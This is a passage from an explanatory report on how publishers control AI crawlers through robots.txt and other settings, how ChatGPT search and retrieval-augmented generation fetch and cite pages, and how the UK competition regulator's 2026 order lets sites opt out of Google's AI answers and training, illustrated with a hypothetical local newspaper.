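Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 domains behind three training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. According to Chowdhury, they found that robots.txt barely restricted AI crawlers in April 2023, but a year later restricted them on sites supplying more than 5 percent of the datasets' tokens. On the most actively maintained sites, the share was over a quarter. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt, so a crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss many of the publishers' objections.

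The sites that object are not a random sample. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, took 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, and looked in their robots.txt files for rules on 63 AI-related crawler names and control tokens. Of the sites that had a valid file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely barred at least one of these names, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Copies of the files in the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, showed how fast this had changed:

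| Share of sites barring the crawler completely | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, reputable sites | 16.28% | 52.54% |
| GPTBot, misinformation sites | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| CCBot, reputable sites | 4.79% | 48.31% |
| CCBot, misinformation sites | 0.97% | 3.14% |

The difference between reputable and misinformation sites is much smaller when blocking is measured at the server. The researchers requested each homepage under the name ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, and compared the result with a request under a neutral name. About 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites appeared to block ClaudeBot. Under an older Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent. Misinformation sites may therefore be less open than their robots.txt files suggest, at least to some crawlers. The study doesn't show why, but a hosting company's default settings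 could block a crawler without the site's owner having thought about AI.

Publishers have since extended their restrictions to archives that were not built for AI. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab count cited in Techdirt's *internet archive*. An earlier Nieman Lab report found that large publishers were limiting access because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) argue in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that the most valuable content is the most likely to be withheld. Their organisations, Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, campaign for an open web, but the figures for news sites are consistent with their argument.

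### What the missing pages may change

If reputable sites block CCBot more often than misinformation sites do, misinformation could make up a larger share of a dataset. As a rough example, suppose 900 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites each have the same amount of text. If CCBot could fetch everything, misinformation sites would supply 10 percent of the text. If the sites blocked CCBot at the rates recorded in May 2025, it could fetch pages from about 465 reputable sites and 97 misinformation sites, and the misinformation sites' share would rise to 17 percent.

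The share in an actual training dataset could be different. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any datasets, and they say they cannot link a site's rules to its presence in one. Developers filter for quality, can give trusted sources more weight, and can buy licences from publishers that block crawlers. Other sites also repeat much of what newspapers report. But filters that select for fluent, well-formed English may not remove well-written falsehoods. The researchers also worry about a loop in which models learn from misinformation and help people produce more of it, which crawlers then collect.

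Any such effect should be strongest for recent events. If a newspaper barred CCBot in 2024, its reporting from 2019 may still be in the archive and in datasets built from it, but its reporting on the 2026 floods will be missing unless another site has copied it.

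## ChatGPT search and pages fetched to answer a question

On the evening of 12 November, someone near Ostermere asks ChatGPT, "How many homes flooded here, and is the bridge open?" The model's training ended before the flood, so ChatGPT has to find the Gazette's article or another report while the person waits. OpenAI documents part of this process, researchers have observed more from outside, and the rest is inference from how such systems normally work.

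### From the question to the search

ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and users can also start a search themselves. In the version for software developers, the model can choose whether to search, according to OpenAI's *Web search*. Reasoning models can also open a page or look for text within it.

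ChatGPT typically rewrites the question before sending it to an outside search provider. To replace "here" with a place name, ChatGPT may work out a general location from the person's IP address and search for "Ostermere flood houses". After reading the first results, it may send a narrower query, such as "Mill Street bridge closed". OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as one search engine that may receive queries.

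Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these queries for *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* between March and July 2026 by saving the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser. They asked each of two models 80 questions 20 times, and asked two others smaller sets of questions before OpenAI withdrew those two models.

| Model | Queries per answer | Pages found | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
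| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

The last column includes some supporting pages that users may not see listed separately. GPT-5.4 Thinking usually searched in several rounds, and over half of its later queries were limited to a particular website. Three of the four models never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English about two-thirds of the time, which is unlikely to help local newspapers that publish in Chinese.

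### The index and the live page

ChatGPT can answer from text that OAI-SearchBot collected in advance, or ChatGPT-User can request the live page. In the Gazette's case, the copy from 06:14 has the old figure and the live page has the corrected one. If ChatGPT uses the stored copy, the log will show no request that evening.

OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT chooses between stored text and a live page. Its developer version has a setting that turns off live access, so a model can answer from cached or indexed results alone.

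The index may also favour different pages from those an ordinary search engine favours. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, asked a small OpenAI model 651 questions about home internet service, 13 times each, through the developer version. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Every page it cited came from its own searches. Of the pages those searches returned, 97 percent were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, and 99 percent from Bing's top 30. About half of the pages were on websites that appeared in Google's top 50, so the search often picked a different page from the same site.

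These were commercial questions, and the ChatGPT app may behave differently. Still, the Gazette can't assume that a high Google ranking will get its article into ChatGPT's answer.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Engineers call this general method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's input before the model writes an answer. The model's parameters stay the same. If the added text includes "60 houses are under water", the model is likely to write "60" in its answer, even though it learned nothing about the flood in training.

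A typical RAG system splits pages into passages, since a question usually concerns only a small part of a page. It converts each passage and query into a list of numbers, as Google's RankEmbed does with pages and searches. It then compares the lists, often by cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (a1×b1 + a2×b2) / (length of a × length of b)

length of a = √(a1² + a2²)
```

Dividing by the lengths means that only the direction of each list matters. Two lists that point the same way score 1. In this simplified example, with two numbers per list, the query "Mill Street bridge closed" becomes (3, 4) and "Ostermere flood houses" becomes (4, 3):

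| Passage on the Gazette's page | Numbers | Similarity to the bridge query | Similarity to the houses query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 houses are under water | (12, 5) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| The Mill Street bridge is shut | (5, 12) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Subscribe to the Gazette | (4, −3) | 0.00 | 0.28 |

For the bridge passage and the bridge query, the calculation is (3×5 + 4×12) / (5×13), or 63/65. A system that kept only the best passage for each query would give the model the sentences about the bridge and the houses but not the subscription offer. If it ran only the bridge query, it would miss the number of houses, which is one reason to split a question into several queries.

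The claim that ChatGPT ranks passages this way is an inference, because OpenAI says only that it ranks search results using multiple factors. Chen and Koudas found that a page's rank correlated more strongly with its similarity in meaning to the queries (0.20) than with the words it shared with them (0.08). Both correlations are low, so most of the ranking must depend on other factors.

Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's search returned a text extract for many pages. With GPT-5.5, 16.9 percent of the extracts from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9 percent of those from uncited pages. Longer extracts may give the model more text to use, but the researchers warn that length may reflect the type of source or its position in the results.

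### From the context window to the link

The retrieved text then goes into the context window with the question. Developers can choose a low, medium or high amount of text from search results, and OpenAI limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens. A 600-word article takes up roughly 800 tokens, so about 160 such articles would fit if nothing else were in the window.

The model might answer that 60 houses are under water and the bridge is shut, with a link to the Gazette. In the developer version, OpenAI provides a full list of pages consulted and a shorter list of citations, so a page can be consulted without being linked in the answer.

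The order in which the model receives pages partly determines which ones it links to. Chen and Koudas gave the model eight sources in different orders and found that the same source was cited in 60 percent of answers when it came first and 43 percent when it came last. Some of an answer may also come from training. In 46 percent of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand.

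The results also vary between attempts at the same question. With GPT-5.5, Jiang and colleagues found that 44.5 percent of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one of 20 attempts. If the Gazette's editors ask ChatGPT about the flood once and don't see their article, other people may still get a link to it.

### OpenAI's crawler names

The three main OpenAI user agents to name in the Gazette's robots.txt are OAI-SearchBot, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User. OpenAI treats the settings for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot as independent, so a site can block GPTBot to refuse training and still allow OAI-SearchBot for search. Blocking OAI-SearchBot keeps a site out of ChatGPT's search answers, and a change can take about 24 hours to take effect.

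OpenAI does not use ChatGPT-User's visits to decide what can appear in search. A fourth bot, OAI-AdsBot, visits only pages that advertisers submit, to check that the pages meet OpenAI's policies and to help decide when to show the ads. OpenAI says it does not use data from these visits to train foundation models.

Other companies divide the work differently. This table follows the classification by Mehri and colleagues, with a dash where their main list has no name for that role:

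| Company | Search | Page requested for a user | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | GPTBot |
| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | ClaudeBot |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | – |
| Meta | – | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Meta-ExternalAgent |
| Google | Googlebot | – | Google-Extended |
| Apple | Applebot | – | Applebot-Extended |
| Microsoft | Bingbot | – | – |
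| ByteDance | – | – | Bytespider |
| Common Crawl | – | – | CCBot |

A company with a dash may still do this kind of work. Google, for example, has its own user-triggered fetchers. Google-Extended is a control token, so it will never appear in the Gazette's log. The classification is less certain for Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Common Crawl, whose crawlers' roles Mehri and colleagues took from a community list, and for ByteDance, which publishes no documentation for Bytespider.

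Anthropic uses separate crawler names for the same three purposes as OpenAI, and a fourth, Claude-Agent, for browsers that carry out tasks for users. But blocking one company's crawler can also affect another company's product. Fox (2026) reports in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that Claude's web search uses the search engine Brave, and that a site that blocks Googlebot also blocks Brave. The Gazette could therefore disappear from Claude's answers if it blocks Googlebot, even if it doesn't block any Anthropic crawler.

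### Allowing search and refusing training

If the Gazette wants to appear in AI answers but stay out of training data, it could publish this robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
User-agent: PerplexityBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

Several crawlers can share a group, so the editors could add Meta-ExternalAgent and Bytespider to the second group. If the editors later blocked all other crawlers through the wildcard group, the first group would still allow the search crawlers. The editors would have to copy any rule protecting the drafts into the first group as well.

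In October 2026 OpenAI promised to honour a training opt-out shared by several companies, but it will keep its existing crawler controls, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

### What the opt-outs leave open

OpenAI says it may use one crawl for both search and training, but this applies only to sites that allow both bots. The file above blocks GPTBot, so OpenAI should not train on the copies that OAI-SearchBot collects. A site with no rules for either bot allows both, perhaps because nobody there thought about training.

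A site that blocks GPTBot only at its firewall is less certain to be excluded from training. OpenAI presents the robots.txt rule as the way to refuse training and does not say whether it also treats a rejected request as a refusal. If a rejected request doesn't count, OpenAI could train on a copy that OAI-SearchBot fetched. The Gazette would be safer with a robots.txt rule as well.

ChatGPT-User is harder to block because it may not follow robots.txt. Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed it among the bots that sites could address in robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The revised version lists only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot. Anthropic says that its bots honour robots.txt and that blocking Claude-User stops it from retrieving a site's content in response to a user's query.

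To keep ChatGPT-User away from the flood article, the Gazette would have to refuse its requests at the server. Many sites already act against it. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, reported that customers of Akamai, a web security company, aimed nearly two-thirds of their advanced countermeasures against AI bots at ChatGPT-User. These countermeasures include deliberately slow replies and alternative content. Akamai sells such tools, and its customers may be more likely than other site owners to use them.

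An editor who wants to keep the Gazette out of ChatGPT's search index and also stop ChatGPT from opening its articles at a user's request has to block both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. Blocking only ChatGPT-User would leave the Gazette in the index, and blocking only OAI-SearchBot might not stop ChatGPT from opening an article when a user asks.

Even then, the article's address and headline may appear. OpenAI says that sites barring OAI-SearchBot can still appear as "navigational links". According to OpenAI's help page *Publishers and Developers*, the company's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, may show a barred page's link and title if OpenAI learns the address from another search provider or from links on other pages. The flood article's headline, "River floods 40 houses, Mill Street bridge shut", would answer most of the person's question, but with the old figure for houses flooded.

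OpenAI recommends a noindex tag to prevent this. As with Googlebot, the Gazette would have to let the crawler fetch the page for the tag to work.

### Stored copies and later training

The evidence on how long ChatGPT keeps retrieved pages is thin and rather old. Scrunch's *Significant updates to ChatGPT Search are coming* (March 2025) described signs in website logs that ChatGPT was reusing pages from a cache. OAI-SearchBot requested robots.txt after ChatGPT had used a page, and Scrunch guessed that the bot was checking whether the page was still allowed. TollBit (2025), a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, estimated from its own tests that ChatGPT cached pages for 30 minutes, Gemini for 15 minutes and Claude for more than 16 days.

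If the 30-minute figure still held, a copy cached just before the Gazette's afternoon correction would have expired by the evening. The editors still would not know how long an older version could remain in the search index. Information in ChatGPT's responses also stays in a user's chat history until the user deletes it, so someone who was told "40 houses" will still find that figure there after the index has the correction.

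Retrieved text might also end up in training data through users' conversations. Atlas users can agree to let OpenAI train on their data, but OpenAI says that even then it will not train on web pages that bar GPTBot. If the Gazette bars GPTBot, a subscriber who opens the flood article in Atlas should not add it to the training data by doing so.

OpenAI makes no equivalent promise, on that help page or in its crawler documentation, about pages retrieved in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The promise for Atlas refers to web pages, so it may not cover the model's own answers. An answer that paraphrases the flood article contains much of the article's information but is not a copy of the page. OpenAI could exclude such answers from training too, but a rule about GPTBot does not clearly require it to.

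### How startups use these controls

The study by Mehri and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows how one group of sites uses the separate names. They drew a random sample of 600, reflecting the mix of industries and company ages, from 2,752 websites of business-software and financial-technology companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. They requested each site's robots.txt once and checked the rules for 22 crawler names on six common paths, including the homepage, the blog and the pricing page. They could determine the rules for 569 sites.

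Three of the 569 sites (0.5 percent) blocked an AI search crawler from any of these paths, five blocked a user-triggered fetcher, and 18 (3.2 percent) blocked a training crawler. Fifteen of those 18 blocked a training crawler by name, so those rules were probably not a side effect of a general ban. Ninety-eight sites had specific rules for GPTBot, but only 11 blocked it from any of the six paths.

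At least 555 of the 569 sites therefore allowed both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot on all the tested paths, so OpenAI could use a single crawl of those pages for both training and search.

The researchers set the study's main rules before collecting the full sample and released the results for each site without naming it. Other people can check the calculations but can't look up the original files. The study didn't test whether crawlers obeyed the sites' rules or whether firewalls blocked the crawlers. It covered only each company's main website, so a separate address for documentation could have had different rules.

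All four authors are founders of Elementera AI, which funded the study and sells measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers. The paper also links to the company's free tools for checking and writing robots.txt files. The authors therefore have a reason to encourage interest in AI crawlers, but no obvious reason to prefer a low or high count of blocked ones.

Other surveys find that sites block training crawlers more often than search crawlers, although the rates vary. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covered 8,419 sites with valid robots.txt files, of which 8.4 percent disallowed GPTBot and 2.9 percent disallowed OAI-SearchBot. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in the subject. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news-industry standards body IPTC, found that about 38 percent of the publishers' sites it covered blocked GPTBot from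 the whole site.

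## Google's AI answers and the UK opt-out order

OpenAI has separate crawlers for search and training, while Google relies mainly on Googlebot for both. According to the *Consultation* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, Google uses the pages Googlebot copies for ordinary search results, AI answers within Google Search, separate AI services such as the Gemini chatbot, and developing the models behind them. In June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let sites refuse the AI uses while staying in search.

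Googlebot is therefore a mixed-use crawler, meaning that the pages it copies are used for more than one purpose. A single Googlebot request recorded in the Ostermere Gazette's log could lead to a search listing, a sentence in an AI answer and a tiny change in a model's parameters.

### How one copy reaches several products

Google Search shows AI answers in two main forms. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary results of some searches, and AI Mode is a conversational version of search. By June 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

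If someone searches Google for "Ostermere flood how many homes" on the evening of 12 November, Google's model may send several related searches at once, such as "Ostermere houses under water" and "Mill Street bridge". The ordinary ranking systems then find pages in the search index, and Google uses specific information from those pages for the answer, according to PPC Land (2026), which cites Google's guidance to site owners. Basing an answer on retrieved pages is called grounding.

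Google takes the text from its index, so it can write the overview without visiting the Gazette again and may still give the old figure of 40 houses.

Gemini can also ground its answers in Google's search index, as can Vertex AI, a service that lets other companies build products on Google's models. Training is a separate use of web content. Google trains its Gemini models on web pages and other material, and its search division can then fine-tune those models (train them further) for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

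### What each control stops

The Gazette has four main ways to limit these uses. The last one, a setting in Google's Search Console service for site owners, has been available only since 2026.

| Control | Search listing | AI Overviews and AI Mode answers | Gemini and Vertex AI answers | Training of Gemini models | Training of search AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule barring Googlebot | Stops it, except perhaps a bare link | Stops it | Stops it | Stops use of new Googlebot copies | Stops use of new Googlebot copies |
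| nosnippet | Removes only the extract | Stops it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Google-Extended | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Stops future use | Stops future use, according to Google's 2026 help page |
| Search Console setting | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The first row follows from how crawling works. If Googlebot cannot fetch a page, it has no new text to pass on, although Google may still have older copies or get the text elsewhere.

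Most publishers depend too heavily on traffic from Google to block Googlebot. The CMA analysed data from 13 news and press publishers and found that Google Search and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, supplied 37 percent of their online referrals. That was more than all other outside sources combined.

The nosnippet rule is less drastic, but it leaves readers with little to help them decide whether to click. The CMA cites Google research in which showing less detail about publishers' pages cut traffic to those publishers by 45 percent. Google published that figure in 2019 while arguing against parts of a planned EU copyright law, so it had an interest in showing that extracts were valuable to publishers. The research also predates AI Overviews. Still, the research suggests that a publisher using nosnippet to stay out of AI answers could lose many of its ordinary search visitors.

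### Why Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews

Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI published the name GPTBot. It is a control token, a name in robots.txt that belongs to no separate crawler and governs only how Google uses its copies. The Gazette could add these lines:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /news/
```

Googlebot would still fetch the flood article. But once Google had read the new robots.txt file, which can take up to 24 hours, it would stop using the article to train future Gemini models or to ground answers in Gemini and Vertex AI. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the article's search ranking would not change.

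The article could still appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode because Google treats them as part of Search, which publishers control in robots.txt under the name Googlebot. A Gemini answer and an AI Overview can both use the same sentence from the same index, but Google-Extended covers only the Gemini answer, because the division is by Google product and not by how the text is used. An editor who took Google-Extended for a general AI opt-out would wrongly assume that it covered AI Overviews, which are probably the AI product the paper's readers are most likely to see.

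Google did not mention grounding in its description of the token until April 2025, and publishers later told the CMA that they were still unsure what the token covered.

Fewer publishers block Google-Extended than block some AI crawlers. In December 2025 BuzzStream, which sells software for online publicity, found that 46 percent of 100 leading UK and US news sites blocked the token, compared with 62 percent for GPTBot and 75 percent for CCBot, as Rijo reports. Among the US sites, 58 percent blocked Google-Extended, compared with 29 percent of the UK sites. Some publishers may have doubted Google's assurance that the token does not affect ranking, but the survey does not show their reasons.

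### Evidence from the US search trial

Testimony in the Google Search antitrust case made the limits of Google-Extended clearer. At a remedies hearing in federal court in Washington in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice president of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, said the opt-out from training covered DeepMind's work but not that of other parts of Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025).

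A Department of Justice lawyer, Diana Aguilar, asked whether the search organisation, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on data that publishers had opted out of. Collins answered, "Correct — for use in search," as quoted in Futurism's *Permission Planted*. So at that time, even if a site blocked Google-Extended, Google could use its text both to ground AI Overviews and to train the models that generated them.

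Collins did not know how much more data the search organisation had than DeepMind. Aguilar then produced an internal document dated 26 August 2024. Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens after filtering out material from publishers that had opted out, according to *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt out*, a Bloomberg report in Deccan Herald.

Collins confirmed only that the search organisation could use data like those 80 billion tokens, which doesn't establish Futurism's conclusion that Google was still training search AI on them. The 160 billion tokens are unlikely to be everything Google had collected for training. The public FineWeb dataset contains 15 trillion tokens, almost 100 times as many, so the document may well have described a single source or a selected set. The document is good evidence that opt-outs removed a large share of some training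 data, but a poor basis for estimating their effect on Gemini as a whole.

Another trial exhibit listed Google's options for publisher controls. techyes' *Google ai overviews search publisher data choice* describes two of them. The first would have let publishers stop Google's models from using their pages in real time, but not from training on them for features such as AI Overviews. Google marked this as a "hard red line". The second would have added no controls, and publishers could have left Search entirely "if not satisfied". Google labelled this "likely unstable".

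The first of these options closely resembles the Search Console setting that Google began testing in June 2026, which stops grounding but not training. The list shows that Google had considered separating the two uses before the UK regulator required it to, though it does not prove that the option was technically easy.

The plaintiffs asked the court for remedies for publishers, arguing that these would also help Google's rivals get data. The court's September 2025 remedies ruling did not include an opt-out for publishers.

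### How the UK order came about

The CMA began investigating Google Search in January 2025, under a new law on large technology companies. It found that Google handled more than 90 percent of general searches in the UK. On 10 October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose binding rules called conduct requirements. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of Search, but not the Gemini chatbot.

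On 28 January 2026 the CMA began consulting on a draft requirement on publishers' content. Google responded the same day in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, saying it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of AI features in Search. It added that any new control had to "avoid breaking Search" and be simple enough for site owners to use. At a conference in London two weeks later, a senior Google executive called the work a "huge engineering project", according to PPC Land. In March Google told the CMA that it was developing the control.

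The draft did not cover fine-tuning of the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google wanted to keep it that way. Google argued that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information and does not create a substitute for a publisher's website, according to Press Gazette's *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google in UK*. Many publishers replied that Google could get around an opt-out from grounding by fine-tuning on the same pages, and that if their text was useful for fine-tuning, they should be able to bargain over it.

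The CMA changed its position and added fine-tuning to the final order. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, reports that Google had by then confirmed it could keep withheld text out of future fine-tuning, although it couldn't remove text already used.

The CMA imposed the order on 3 June 2026. Most of it took effect on 3 December 2026, and the part on controls for individual pages takes effect on 3 March 2027. The order will run until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it. Google's first compliance report is due by 3 January 2027.

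### What the order requires

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the legal text of the order, defines a "publisher" as anyone who puts content on the web, so the order protects a plumber's website as well as the Gazette. Publishers can be anywhere in the world, but the rules on AI uses apply only to what Google shows people in the UK. An American newspaper can therefore rely on those rules for an AI Overview shown in Leeds, but no publisher, including the Gazette, can rely on them for one shown in Lyon.

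Google must let publishers stop it from using pages collected for Search to ground answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and other products such as Gemini. In AI Overviews and AI Mode, the controls must work for individual directories and, from March 2027, for individual pages. Publishers wanted separate controls for these two features, but the CMA thought this could make the choice too complicated.

Google also may not get around a refusal by acquiring the same content from another source. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* give the example of knowingly paying someone else to crawl the site. But the CMA considers it reasonable for Google to use open-source datasets whose content was obtained legally. Many publishers objected to this exception, partly because the legality of some open-source datasets is disputed.

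**Training.** Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training for both Gemini models and the models used for AI answers in Search. The CMA expects Google to do this by expanding Google-Extended, which would close the gap Collins described in 2025. Google does not have to remove text already added to its search AI models.

Google-Extended also ties training to grounding in Gemini, so a publisher can't refuse training and still appear in Gemini's grounded answers. Publishers asked for separate controls. Google objected that publishers would then get traffic from AI answers without contributing to the models that produce those answers. The CMA did not require separate controls.

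Google must not penalise a site for opting out, for example by moving it down the ordinary results or removing its extracts. The CMA accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. Google can still promote the benefits of taking part and make deals with publishers about their use of the controls. A separate order of 17 June 2026 requires Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

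**Attribution.** Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately in its search AI features and to give readers a clear way to reach them. It may consider design, user experience and the variety of sources. The order does not require a link to every page that influences an answer. An earlier draft of the notes referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but the CMA dropped the phrase because it was ambiguous and such content is hard to identify.

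Google must also explain how it tries to make answers factual and how it measures their accuracy, but it does not have to publish accuracy scores. The CMA rejected a special complaints process for wrong attributions as too burdensome, since Google's index covers several billion websites.

**Data.** Google must give publishers clear figures on how people engage with their content in search AI features. The CMA expects these to include impressions (how often Google displayed the content), clicks, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). Google must separate these figures from those for ordinary search results, but it may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

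Publishers must also be able to identify visits that came from an AI answer. The Gazette could then check whether those readers stayed longer or subscribed more often than others, without relying on Google's measure of quality.

### How the Search Console setting works

Google began testing its new setting with some UK site owners on the day of the order. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google had released the setting to site owners everywhere by 1 September. The worldwide release went beyond the CMA's order, which covers only AI answers shown in the UK.

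Google includes every site unless its owner opts out. If the editors select "exclude", Google stops using the Gazette's text in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, and stops linking to the Gazette there. According to Google's help page *Search generative AI control*, most content disappears from these features within a day or two, though some can take longer.

The setting applies to a "property", which can be a whole domain or only the addresses that begin with a certain prefix. According to Google's help page, different directories can have different settings, although PPC Land describes the setting as a control for entire domains. The Gazette could exclude everything under /news/ and leave its sports reports in AI answers. A property inherits the setting of the one above it unless the owner changes it.

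A property for addresses beginning with "https://www." does not cover the same pages without "www". If the Gazette uses both forms, the editors should apply the setting to the whole domain. Until controls for individual pages are available, they could use nosnippet to keep a single article out of AI answers, but the article would also lose its ordinary extract.

To stay in ordinary search and refuse all the AI uses in the table, the Gazette would need both the Search Console setting and Google-Extended. According to the help page, site owners can use Google-Extended to limit training of the models behind AI answers in Search. But in September 2026, according to Rijo, Google's crawler documentation defined Google-Extended only in terms of Gemini and Vertex AI. A site owner who read only that documentation would not know that Google-Extended had a wider effect.

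Even with both controls in place, Google may still use the Gazette's pages for machine learning that helps its systems understand the language of searches and websites. Search engines used machine learning in a similar way for ranking long before AI Overviews.

### Can Google separate search from AI answers?

Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product, not a set of separable features. Google uses the models behind AI answers for other search tasks, including ranking, so it said that withholding a site's text from fine-tuning could make Google worse at judging whether that site was relevant to a search. It also argued that controls for individual pages would require constant recrawling and give users a confusing mixture of answers. It added that people increasingly move between AI Overviews and AI Mode as if they were one service.

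These arguments have some force, because a ranking model and an answer-writing model can share parameters, and no setting can divide those parameters into a search part and an AI part. But the order only requires Google to keep certain pages out of AI answers and future training, which is much easier.

Google's later statements also weakened its case. It told the CMA that it could introduce controls for individual pages in nine months, and that it didn't expect to need an additional control for fine-tuning. The CMA found no evidence that page controls would require more crawling. Google then released a setting that it says removes a site from AI answers without affecting its ordinary ranking. So Google can separate the search results users see from the AI answers they see, even if the models behind them remain closely connected.

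Many publishers wanted a more visible separation, with one crawler for search and another for AI. The Gazette could then bar the AI crawler in robots.txt or refuse it at the server, and see that crawler's visits in its log. Guardian Media Group argued that separate crawlers would make the purpose of each visit clearer.

The CMA considered separate crawlers about as effective as better controls, but more expensive. By one estimate it cites, Googlebot made about half of all web crawler requests in May 2025. A second crawler covering the whole web would add a small cost for each site, but a large one in total. The CMA also pointed out that separate crawlers would not remove the need to check what happens inside Google. Google could still pass Googlebot's copies to an AI product even if the Gazette had blocked the AI crawler.

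### What a site loses by opting out

Some publishers told the CMA that they might not feel able to use the opt-out because AI Overviews are so prominent. A site that opts out keeps its ordinary listing, but it may appear below an AI answer based on its competitors' work. Guardian Media Group complained that Google had promoted AI Overviews over ordinary results while the CMA was still working on the rules.

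The problem is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 10,000 people search for news of the flood, and Google would show them an AI Overview whether or not the Gazette takes part:

| Situation | Clicks from the AI Overview | Clicks from the ordinary listing | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gazette is included | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| The Gazette opts out, but other sites supply the answer | 0 | 430 | 430 |
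| Google shows no AI Overview | 0 | 800 | 800 |

The figures are invented, but they show why evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks does not by itself mean a site should opt out. The Gazette cannot choose the third row on its own. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will remain in AI answers and may look similar to the excluded site's. Google could take the number of houses from the regional site that republished the Gazette's report.

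A publisher has more bargaining power when nobody else has the story. If only the Gazette knew why the Mill Street bridge had failed, Google might be unable to answer that question without the paper's reporting, and readers would have to visit the Gazette's site. A large group of publishers opting out together could have a similar effect. Most ordinary news is easier to replace, which is why some publishers asked the CMA to move faster on fair terms, including payment. The CMA thinks the opt-out will improve publishers' bargaining position and says it will consider further measures if needed.

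Sites that opt out may also lose more as Google moves more of its results into AI features. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Top Stories, a group of news links, had begun to appear inside AI Overviews. Google does not link to excluded sites within AI Overviews, so a newspaper that opts out could lose those links too.

Publishers have had to decide whether to opt out with only incomplete data to guide them. Google's first reports on AI features gave impressions, pages, countries, devices and dates, but not clicks. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that site owners needed click data to decide. The reports still tracked impressions when they reached all sites at the end of August, according to *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (Southern, 2026).

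From impressions alone, the Gazette could learn that AI answers had displayed its article 20,000 times, but not whether anyone had visited. With the click data that the UK order requires, it could fill in the first row of the table. It couldn't fill in the other two rows from either kind of data, because they describe what would have happened under a different choice. The Gazette could roughly estimate the second row by excluding one directory for a few weeks and comparing its traffic with that of similar directories.

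### The EU investigation and the Penske lawsuit

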